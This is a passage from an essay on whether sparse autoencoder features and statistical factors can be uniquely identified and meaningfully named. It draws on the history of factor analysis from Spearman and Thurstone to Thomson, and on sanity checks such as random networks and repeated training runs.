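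The theorem covers models with far fewer factors than measurements. An activation supplies hundreds or thousands of measurements, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has even more directions. A trained sparse autoencoder also computes each direction's strength directly from the activation, so the strengths themselves are not in doubt. They are uncertain only as estimates of some hidden quantity that produced the activation, if a researcher treats them that way.

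### Independence

Independent component analysis fixes the rotation by assuming that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Suppose two independent factors each take any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a point at the far left or right corner must be near the middle vertically. So the rotated coordinates are not independent, and a method that looks for independence can reject them. Moran and Aragam give the general result that if the measurements are a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian factors, the loadings are unique up to order and scale. If two of the factors are Gaussian, the loadings are no longer unique.

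*Identifiable and interpretable nonparametric factor analysis* (Xu, Winter and colleagues, 2025) simulates ten measurements driven by two independent factors, one with a two-peaked distribution and the other with a heavily skewed one. A Gaussian factor model fitted the data well, but data generated from it had the wrong shape. The paper's method, which allows non-Gaussian factors, recovered both factors.

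Independence is a strong assumption, since ripe bananas also tend to be bruised. It is also not enough when the mixing is nonlinear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for *disentanglement*, the attempt to learn a representation in which each component tracks one underlying factor. Any set of two or more independent factors *z* with a probability density can be scrambled in infinitely many ways into new factors *f*(*z*) that have the same distribution, although each new factor depends on all the old ones. If *g* is the process that turns *z* into data, then undoing the scrambling and applying *g* turns *f*(*z*) into the same data. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot determine which set of factors produced it, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled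 Representations* (2020) explains that this is true even with infinite data.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data. Real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit, so disentanglement may still be possible, but the method needs an assumption from outside the data. Locatello and colleagues tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets whose true factors were known. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels, which nobody has for an unfamiliar concept.

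### Sparsity

Sparse autoencoders avoid the general impossibility by assuming that each activation is a sum of a few directions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition under which this assumption makes the strengths of those directions unique, provided the dictionary is already known. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can be scaled by non-zero numbers to sum to zero. If an activation uses at most *m* directions and the spark is greater than 2*m*, there is only one way to write that activation with *m* or fewer directions. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*m* directions that sums to zero, which the spark rules out.

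The previous section's three directions, 120 degrees apart, have a spark of 3 because all three can cancel but no two can. An activation's decomposition is therefore guaranteed to be unique only if it can use no more than one direction. With two allowed, the activation (0.5, 0.87) could be the first two directions at strength 1 or the third at strength −1. Forbidding negative strengths removes the ambiguity in this small case.

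Interpretability researchers also have to learn the dictionary, which requires more assumptions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions from a true dictionary, each with a nonnegative strength. They also assume that no combination of up to 2*K* directions comes close to cancelling out, and that the data contain every combination of *K* features at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation with fewer than *K* features. A dictionary with fewer directions than the true one must use at least 2*K* features on some inputs.

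They explain the intuition with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until a tree appears alone and the speaker needs a second word to subtract the pavement. But if trees and pavements always appeared together, nothing in the data would distinguish them. Likewise, if every photograph taken under the supermarket's yellow lamp also showed the same scratched counter, a decomposition could not separate the lamp from the counter.

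Dictionaries used in practice are probably too small to hold every direction a network uses. Under somewhat different conditions, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that a small dictionary still recovers the most common true features, and that larger dictionaries recover progressively rarer features. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a close match in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 entries. These results fit the theory, but the dictionaries could also match because they share the biases of the training method. If the theory is right, rare concepts would be among the last to appear, which is a problem for discovery because rarity is one reason people might not have a word for something.

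An autoencoder can also find something different from what an ideal search would find. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that sparse autoencoders recover all the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input contains at most one true feature. The proof does not cover the Gemma dictionary from the previous section, which has dozens of features active on each token, but that dictionary could still be correct.

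In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders that share the dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally accurately while switching on different features for some inputs. Two researchers could therefore agree on an unfamiliar feature's direction but disagree about which photographs activate it. Nelson and colleagues recommend comparing both feature directions and activation strengths across training runs. They call agreement on both a prerequisite for recovering the true concepts, since nobody can check the recovery itself without already knowing those concepts.

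### Interventions

Causal representation learning uses changes in how the data arise as extra information. If the supermarket photographs the same bananas with the lamp on and then off, any difference between the two sets must come from the lamp. The factors no longer have to be independent, because an intervention like this changes one of them without directly changing the others. Moran and Aragam describe a result by Squires and colleagues for linear mixtures of factors that influence one another. Recovering which factor influences which requires at least one intervention on every factor, and one per factor is enough if it completely overrides that factor's usual causes.

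The intervention has to separate the factors. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in unknown ways. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot recover either one separately. The lamp experiment would fail in the same way if staff replaced the old bananas with fresh ones whenever they switched off the lamp.

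Ablating a feature inside a network does not provide the same information. In the banana example, setting A to zero would change the predicted softness, just as setting ripeness to zero would. An ablation can show that a component affects the output, but a component from a rotated solution could affect it too.

### Unique components without a meaning

A decomposition is unique only under a given rule, and that rule may have little to do with meaning. One old way to fix the rotation in factor analysis is to let the first measurement depend only on the first factor, the second only on the first two, and so on. This gives a unique answer, but Moran and Aragam object that it ties the factors to whichever measurements come first. Listing the measurements in another order could give a different answer, also unique under the same rule.

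Principal component analysis has a similar problem. Its first component is the direction along which the data vary most, and there is normally only one such direction. But measuring the bananas' length in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies the variance of that measurement by 100, which can turn the component towards length. Moran and Aragam note that principal components are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. They distinguish between whether people can interpret a component at all and whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. Uniqueness helps only with the first, and what counts as meaningful depends on the purpose. For example, the yellow lamp might be a unique component but get in the way of someone studying fruit.

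Researchers often use outside information to find meaningful components, such as labels or an outcome that the components must predict. An outcome such as shelf life is more useful than labels for finding components that have no name.

A component can also be real without having a name. Peeters argues that a successful factor model justifies belief in its factors even if no one can describe them, and warns that naming a factor neither explains it nor shows that it exists. I agree about names, but the argument applies only if the model adequately describes how the data arose. Good fit alone doesn't show this, since A and B fit the banana data as well as ripeness and size do.

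### A feature nobody recognises

When several decompositions fit equally well, researchers can choose the one whose features they recognise. This is risky even for familiar concepts, and it is impossible for a feature that nobody recognises. Such a feature might be a concept people lack, or it might be like A, an odd mixture of two things they know well. Joshi and colleagues point out that low reconstruction error and high sparsity do not distinguish these possibilities. Rejecting every solution that looks strange would discard the unfamiliar structure along with the mixtures.

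If the activations are sparse sums of well-separated directions, and the data combine those directions in enough ways, then the mathematics supports a strange feature in the best sparse dictionary as strongly as a familiar one. Researchers can partly check these conditions, for instance by looking for features that always occur together.

Researchers can also train a larger dictionary and see whether the strange feature splits into separate features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found a feature in a dictionary of 4,096 entries that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* films. In their dictionary of 131,072 entries, electrical transformers and the film robots had separate features. A feature that doesn't split could still be a mixture of things that always occur together in the data. Researchers would then need new data in which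 those things occur separately.

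## What a century of factor analysis shows about naming statistical factors

Psychologists have been extracting unnamed quantities from tables of numbers since 1904. Like interpretability researchers, they had to decide what to call these quantities and whether the names referred to anything. Their longest dispute is about *g*, a general factor in mental tests. They agree on much of the statistics but not on what *g* is.

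### Spearman's general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman wanted to measure intelligence without relying on anybody's opinion of what it was. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared how pupils at a preparatory school ranked in four school subjects, in music, and in a test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear. For the pitch test, he used only the 22 pupils who took music lessons. He found these correlations:

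| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and a subject that correlates strongly with one of the others tends to correlate strongly with all of them. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. A single shared factor would produce it, because the correlation between subjects *i* and *j* would then be the product of their loadings on that factor:

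*r<sub>ij</sub>* = *λ<sub>i</sub>λ<sub>j</sub>*

It follows that for any four tests, three products must be equal:

*r*<sub>12</sub>*r*<sub>34</sub> = *r*<sub>13</sub>*r*<sub>24</sub> = *r*<sub>14</sub>*r*<sub>23</sub>

For the four school subjects, the products are close, at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. Spearman's school later used the differences between such products, called tetrad differences, to test whether one factor was enough.

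Spearman also corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. He divided the average correlation between two groups of measures by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each group. At a village school, ratings of the children's intelligence had an average correlation of only 0.38 with tests of their hearing, sight and touch. The ratings correlated 0.55 with one another and the sensory tests 0.25, so the corrected correlation was 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. He concluded that what the ratings had in common was identical to what the sensory tests had in common.

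Spearman checked the formula with a target made of numbered bands. A man and a woman each shot at a series of bands, and the numbers they hit had a correlation of 0.52. The corrected figure was 1.00, which he knew was right because they had aimed at the same series. This is good evidence for the formula, but he did not know that only one thing lay behind the children's results.

In 1904, Spearman used the name "General Intelligence" provisionally, wrote of a common "Function (or group of Functions)", declined to discuss its nature, and asked for far more evidence. He later suggested that *g* was a kind of mental energy, though the correlations could be explained without it.

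### Thurstone's several abilities

In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone objected that Spearman's test showed less than people thought. He pointed out that if one factor is enough to describe a table of correlations, then so are two, three or ten. He compared this to describing a particle's motion with either one arrow or a separate arrow for each axis, where the choice is a matter of convenience.

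The general factor also depends on which tests researchers choose. Thurstone explained that researchers could easily assemble several sets of tests that each passed Spearman's criterion, either by choosing tests with only one thing in common or by discarding those that didn't fit. Each set would have its own general factor. If researchers mixed tests from different sets, one factor would no longer be enough, and they would have to decide which of the earlier factors was *g*.

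Thurstone illustrated this with twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman's theory. He found that two factors were needed to explain the tests, which fell into a verbal group and a perceptual group. Brown had taken the perceptual group to represent *g* and attributed the remainder to verbal ability. Thurstone thought it would be just as logical to call the verbal group general and treat perception as the special ability. He described Spearman's choice of reference tests as "statistically arbitrary", though psychologists might have other reasons for it.

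Thurstone preferred to name clusters of tests, because a cluster stays together however one rotates the factors. In one study, 1,300 people each underlined the adjectives they might use to describe somebody they knew well. Five factors accounted for the correlations among sixty adjectives. "Friendly", "congenial", "broad-minded", "generous" and "cheerful" formed one cluster, and "persevering", "hard-working" and "systematic" formed another.

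The largest cluster Thurstone found consisted of insults, including "haughty", "sarcastic", "grasping" and "cynical". He thought that people who apply one bad name to a man are likely to apply many others, so he did not conclude that he had discovered a type of person. The cluster reflected the raters' dislike at least as much as the people they were rating, which he could not have learned from the correlations alone.

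The adjective "talented" had the opposite problem, because nearly 0.60 of its variance was reliable but unrelated to the five factors. Thurstone guessed that it referred to intellectual ability, which no other adjective on the list covered. Factor analysis finds only what several measurements share, so it could not find a factor for intellect in this list. He planned to repeat the study with more words for intellectual ability.

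Thurstone was also unsure what to call some of the factors he found. His wife, Thelma Thurstone, analysed students' attitudes to subjects such as birth control, divorce, communism and the church, and found a strong common factor. The Thurstones called it radicalism, but he acknowledged that "religion" might fit as well. He recommended that researchers treat such names as temporary and redefine them as they ran new experiments. He later proposed a set of primary mental abilities. New World Encyclopedia's *L. L. Thurstone* lists seven, including verbal comprehension, word fluency and number facility.

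### A general factor without a general cause

Spearman and Thurstone disagreed about how many factors to use. Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, asked whether a factor had to correspond to a cause. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that Thomson realised as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general factor. He showed this with a model of the mind made up of many small, independent elements he called bonds.

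Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, and each person has a strength for each bond that is unrelated to all their other strengths. A test uses a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths on those bonds. Test A uses 6,400 bonds, or a fraction of 0.64, and test B uses 4,900, or 0.49. On average, test B will include 49% of test A's bonds, so they will share 3,136. If all bonds vary equally, the correlation between the tests is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

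3,136/√(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

If test C uses 3,600 bonds, or 0.36 of the total, it correlates 0.48 with test A and 0.42 with test B. A single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on tests A, B and C fits all three correlations exactly, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

A good fit to three tests shows little, because one factor can fit most sets of three positive correlations. But a fourth test that uses 2,500 bonds has average correlations of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the others, and a loading of 0.5 fits all three. Spearman's three products are all 0.168. In general, two tests that use fractions *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>* of the bonds have an average correlation of √*p<sub>i</sub>* × √*p<sub>j</sub>*. This is exactly the form that a single factor predicts, with loadings √*p<sub>i</sub>* and √*p<sub>j</sub>*.

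The factor in this example corresponds to the sum of a person's strengths on all 10,000 bonds. This sum has a correlation of 6,400/√(6,400 × 10,000), or 0.8, with test A, and its correlations with the other tests also equal their loadings. But no mechanism in the person has to add up the bonds, and no single bond has more than a tiny effect on any score.

In *Measuring mental capacity*, a later comparison of Spearman's and Thomson's models, Bartholomew and colleagues call the two "statistically indistinguishable" but say they imply radically different accounts of the brain. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and notes that Thomson himself did not think it described how the mind physically works. But the model can serve as a counterexample without being a true description, because Thomson needed only to show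 that scores with no common cause could produce the same correlations.

If psychologists could intervene, they could tell the two models apart. Strengthening one bond should slightly improve only the tests that use it, while strengthening a true common cause should improve every test in proportion to its loading. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a page of online notes, suggests that a statistical test based on geometry might also distinguish them. A factor model with few factors confines people's expected scores to a flat surface, whereas a model with more abilities than tests does not. Noise in the scores would make this difference hard to detect.

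Another alternative does without a common cause by letting abilities help one another. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), propose that cognitive processes interact as a child develops. A larger vocabulary makes reading easier, for example, and reading teaches new words. They call this mutualism, after the ecologists' term for species that benefit each other. Each process *i* has its own limit, *K<sub>i</sub>*, and the other processes raise the level *x<sub>i</sub>* that it eventually reaches:

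*x<sub>i</sub>* = *K<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>j</sub> *M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*

Here *M<sub>ij</sub>* is how much process *j* helps process *i*. Suppose there are four processes whose limits are unrelated and equally variable, and each gains a tenth of the level of each of the others. Each pair of final levels then has a correlation of 0.27. A single factor with four loadings of 0.52 fits these correlations perfectly, but it summarises a history of interactions.

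Unlike Thomson's model, this one makes predictions about development, because the correlations should depend on how the processes have interacted over time. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) argues that psychologists need mechanistic models of this kind to explain why abilities correlate.

### Boxes with known dimensions

Psychologists tested their methods on objects whose structure they knew, because nobody knows the true factors of the mind. In his box problem of 1940, Thurstone made up twenty boxes and used the length, width and height of each to calculate twenty measures, such as the square of the length or the sum of two squared sides. He then ran a factor analysis as though he did not know where the measures came from.

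The analysis returned three factors, which was the right number, but none of them matched a dimension. Thurstone then rotated them towards what he called simple structure, in which each factor has high loadings on its own group of measures and low loadings elsewhere. The rotation recovered length, width and height. The rule uses only the pattern of loadings, so a researcher can apply it to factors that nobody recognises. A sparse autoencoder has a similar sparsity rule, which favours few features for each input rather than few factors for each measure.

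The marketing researcher J. Scott Armstrong also used boxes, but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (1967), he imagined an analyst named Tom Swift who has to classify 63 metal boxes. Swift knows nothing about geometry or metals, so he takes eleven measurements of each box and gives them to a computer. Five of the measurements (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) determine all the others, but Swift's analysis found only three factors, which accounted for 90.7% of the variance.

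| Measurements with loadings above 0.7 | Swift's name for the factor |
|---|---|
| Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, total edge length | Compactness |
| Density, cost per pound | Intensity |
| Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area | Shortness |

When Swift added nine properties of the metals, such as hardness and melting point, he got five factors and called them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Armstrong thought real studies had the same problem. He cited the psychologist Raymond Cattell's analysis of 72 variables for 69 national cultures, which produced twelve factors, including "bourgeois philistinism" and "thoughtful industriousness".

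Armstrong concluded that researchers should state a theory before they look at the results. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, replied that Swift had simply used factor analysis badly. He had kept only components that accounted for more variance than a single measurement, a popular rule that often gives the wrong number of factors. He had also forced the factors to be uncorrelated. But Armstrong had generated the boxes so that length was never less than width, and width never less than thickness, which made the dimensions correlate. When Preacher and MacCallum simulated 10,000 boxes this way, thickness and width had a correlation of 0.60. Thurstone had allowed for correlated dimensions in his own box problem, reasoning that tall boxes tend to be wide and thick as well.

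Armstrong's data no longer existed, so Preacher and MacCallum used a reconstruction by the psychologist Ledyard Tucker. They first repeated Swift's analysis and got nearly the same three components. They then compared the size of each factor with what random data would produce. This suggested keeping four factors, which they allowed to correlate. This time they found thickness, width, length, and a factor that combined density with cost per pound.

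Their reanalysis shows that Armstrong blamed the whole method for several bad choices. Even with better choices, though, Swift would still have combined density and cost. Preacher and MacCallum explain that cost per pound was the only measurement of cost, so the analysis could not give it its own factor, just as Thurstone's could not give one to "talented". Armstrong also used only nine metals, and gold was both the densest and the most expensive, so density and cost were probably correlated in his boxes. A cheap, dense metal would have helped to separate them.

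Swift could also have gone wrong by assuming that a correlation among the boxes he measured would hold for other boxes. Volume and surface area had a correlation of 0.969, so he might have treated them as the same thing. Armstrong notes that a very thin sheet can have as much surface as a cube but far less volume. Swift could have discovered this without a theory of boxes by measuring boxes of a different shape, which is encouraging for researchers who study patterns that no existing theory covers.

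*Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* points out that the box problem and two similar studies, of balls and cups of coffee, were each a single demonstration. A method that works on boxes may fail on data with weaker factors or more noise.

Naming a factor is still a matter of judgment. Tuazon, Olea and Juayong (2026) describe the usual procedure in *FactorFlow*. A researcher reads the measurements with the highest loadings on a factor and looks for a common theme. If the measurements share no theme, the factor may lack a coherent interpretation. The researcher also compares several rotations and keeps the one that makes the most sense, which a standard textbook calls the "WOW" criterion. The FactorFlow program displays two such solutions side by side and uses a language model to draft interpretations. Testers found it easy to use, but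 their ratings do not measure whether the interpretations are true.

### The charge of reification

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, made the best-known attack on *g* in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his successors of *reification*, which means treating a statistical summary as a real thing or cause without separate evidence that it is one. He was especially concerned that people had used *g* to rank human groups and to argue that the ranking was innate.

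Gould argued that a general factor depends on how the researcher places the axes. In Thurstone's rotation, the same correlations give several abilities and no *g*. Gould's second statistical argument was that a strong general component can appear when there is clearly no common cause. His example was a set of quantities that had all risen over the previous ten years, including his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle. Because they rose together, they would all load heavily on one component.

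The psychologists Arthur Jensen and John Carroll defended *g* by pointing out how often it recurs and how much it predicts. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets and found a hierarchy, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broader ones above them and a general factor at the top. According to *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), most researchers now accept such a hierarchy. The hierarchy partly answers Gould's argument about rotation, because the abilities Thurstone identified are correlated. If a researcher allows the factors to correlate, their shared variance reappears as a general factor above them.

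Researchers have also tested Thurstone's worry that each set of tests has its own *g*. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues reported that the general factors from three different batteries of mental tests, all taken by the same 436 adults, had correlations of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. According to an article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, about half of the variance in intelligence scores is stable from age 11 to about 80, and the scores predict important life outcomes.

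These results make *g* far more useful than a component for cheese prices and turtles, and they are evidence that it isn't an accident of one dataset. But they don't distinguish between one cause and the sum of many. In Thomson's model, two broad batteries would both estimate the same total of bonds well, so their general factors would agree closely. That total would be stable if the bonds were, and it would predict success at any job that used many of them.

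Brian Haig, a psychologist who studies scientific method, takes a position between Gould's and Jensen's. He argues that exploratory factor analysis is a way of proposing hypotheses. Correlated scores give a researcher reason to suspect a common cause and investigate it, but other methods have to establish whether it exists. On this view, Spearman's provisional name was legitimate, but it would have been a mistake to stop at the name without investigating the cause further.

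Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who work on the theory of psychological measurement, set a stricter standard in papers from 2003 and 2004. They argue that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this condition because changes in temperature make its liquid expand or contract. Anyone who says a test measures *g* should therefore be able to say how *g* affects the answers.

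A factor that describes differences between people may not describe anything that happens inside one person. For example, faster typists may make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they are more skilled, even though each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. A study that tested each typist once would find a factor linking speed with accuracy, but using that factor to predict what happens when a typist speeds up would give the wrong answer.

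### Construct validity

Psychologists needed a way to judge measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. A committee of the American Psychological Association worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the most influential part of the answer in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which distinguishes four kinds of validity. A test for hiring salespeople, for example, has predictive validity if high scorers go on to sell more. But no single outcome settles whether a questionnaire measures anxiety.

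*Construct validity* is the extent to which many kinds of evidence support the claim that a measure tracks what its users say it tracks. A researcher starts with a theory of how what is being measured should behave. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, scores should rise before an examination, be higher in patients with anxiety disorders than in other people, and fall after effective treatment. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to many successful predictions about very different behaviour than to a few about similar behaviour. If a prediction fails, the measure, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and researchers need to do further work to find out which.

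They call the web of predicted relationships a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. The term is unrelated to neural networks. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in this web, so a scientist can begin with a vague idea and make it more precise as evidence arrives. A name is convenient but neither gives the construct its meaning nor makes it more precise. Researchers can therefore gather the same kind of evidence for an unfamiliar concept, even if the feature representing it has only a number.

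In the supermarket example, suppose the bananas on which feature 212 is strong soften unusually fast in a warm room, come mostly from two plantations, and have less starch when tested in a laboratory. Suppose also that the feature still picks them out when staff photograph them in another shop with another camera, and that its strength does not change when somebody switches on the yellow lamp. The supermarket would then have good reason to think the feature tracks a property of the fruit, even if its staff could only call it "212". The lamp test matters as much as the successful predictions because it rules out a simpler explanation, that the feature responds to the lighting, which would have accounted for some of them.

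Borsboom and colleagues object that a web of relationships is not enough, because a measure can have all the expected correlations even if its supposed cause does not exist. The bonds model shows how this could happen with *g*. Their objection is weaker when the evidence includes experiments, such as the one with the lamp, as well as correlations.

Psychologists have often neglected this work. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that many researchers use the term "construct validity", but few test it the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended. As a result, nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. He adds that without valid measures, we learn little even from results that replicate. Interpretability researchers could repeat this mistake if they show that a feature reappears in every training run but never check what it tracks.

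### How networks differ from minds

Peeters is one of the few people who have compared the two fields in detail, and draws lessons for both psychology and AI. Because indeterminacy shrinks as the number of relevant measurements grows, Peeters suggests that the factor model may be poorly suited to traditional questionnaires, where it has mostly been used, and better suited to data with very many measurements.

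Interpretability researchers can read every number in an activation exactly, whereas Spearman had to estimate how much errors had weakened his correlations. They can also run the same photograph through the network twice and get the same activation, unaffected by memory or fatigue from the first run. The problem that Borsboom and colleagues raised about typists is also less severe, because studies of *g* compare many people, whereas a dictionary describes how one network responds to many inputs.

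The largest difference is that researchers can change a network and run it again. They can set a feature to zero and see whether the prediction changes, while psychologists can't set a person's *g* to zero and repeat the test. Researchers can also change one small part of the network at a time, the kind of experiment that could have decided between Spearman and Thomson.

Psychologists have the advantage of knowing what their tests require people to do. Thurstone could name a factor "verbal ability" because the tests that loaded on it involved words. The 500 numbers in a banana's activation have no such content, so researchers have to infer a feature's meaning from the photographs that activate it and from its effects. Their results therefore depend on their choice of photographs as much as Thurstone's depended on his choice of adjectives. If only one photograph in the collection shows a certain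 kind of mould, a decomposition is unlikely to produce a feature for it, much as "talented" got no factor. If one photographer uses a dirty lens, a feature may reflect who took the photograph, as the cluster of insults reflected the raters.

Thomson's question also takes a different form in a network. Feature 212 might respond to forty small signs, such as the colour of the stem and the dullness of the skin, each adding a little to its strength. Researchers could check this by editing the signs in a photograph one at a time. In a mind made of bonds, the total may exist only in the psychologist's calculation, but later layers of a network may use the total to predict shelf life. It would then be a real cause of the prediction, even though it is a sum. To find out whether the forty signs have a common cause in the banana, researchers would need separate experiments on bananas.

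## Controlled tests of whether a feature belongs to the model or to the method

Experiments on real bananas would waste the supermarket's time if feature 212 were an artifact of the decomposition. Researchers can check for this first on a computer by repeating the analysis with one thing changed, such as the network's weights or the dictionary's random starting point, and looking for the feature again. This works even for a feature that nobody can name, because the comparison uses only directions and strengths.

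### A network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, decomposed networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights and replaced every weight with a random number, matching the average and spread of the trained weights. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model describe the features and score the descriptions.

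In the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks, but in the smallest models they scored worse. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained network with fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that a repeated word had a different input each time. Scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that much of the structure was in the text, and that even a random network preserves it.

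The trained and random networks had different features, but the scores did not reflect this. In the random networks, most features at every depth responded to one or a few particular words, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words.

The supermarket could randomise its network, train a new dictionary on it, and look for a feature that is strong on the same forty photographs as feature 212. If it found one, the pattern would be in the photographs, and the network would not have needed to learn it. The yellow lamp might produce such a feature, since it changes the colour of the whole picture. The pattern can still be real and useful, but it is not evidence that the network discovered anything. If the supermarket found no such feature, training probably contributed something, though feature 212 could still be a mixture of several things.

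Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. In one version, they kept every direction close to its random starting value during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) On language models, their partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting known concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained dictionaries.

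Given these results, a good average score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own directions. However, a direction that has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any given direction perpendicular to that starting value, so training could have turned it a long way towards one of the network's own directions.

### Another random start

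An autoencoder's training begins from random weights, and a different start can lead to a different set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders from different random starts on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Each had about 33,000 features. They paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

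Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Some of these unshared features were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, and only a quarter of all descriptions scored above 0.8. The feature paired with it in the second run had a similarity of about 0.1 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

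Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a similar decoder direction. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and a stricter matching rule.

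The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis, where the data determine a plane but not the axes within it. To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real networks.

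Rerunning the decomposition also showed the problem Heap and colleagues had found with feature descriptions. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across runs, although the descriptions could still score highly.

If feature 212 returned in repeated runs, the supermarket could rule out an accident of the starting point, but not a bias that every run shares or a quirk of the photographs. If feature 212 did not return but the same plane did, the plane would be better to study, since another run would choose different axes within it. If neither returned, there would be little reason to prefer feature 212 to any other direction.

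The runs must also be independent. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) studied archetypal autoencoders, which build each direction as a weighted average of typical activations and had seemed unusually stable. They found that every run had started from the same dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began. With random starts, the average distance between two runs (1 minus the cosine similarity) was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders.

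### More stable dictionaries

Stability depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. "Variance explained" is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Return in at least 95% of runs | Return in at most 5% of runs |
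|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling the features from several runs, keeping those that recurred most often, and briefly training a new dictionary from them. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

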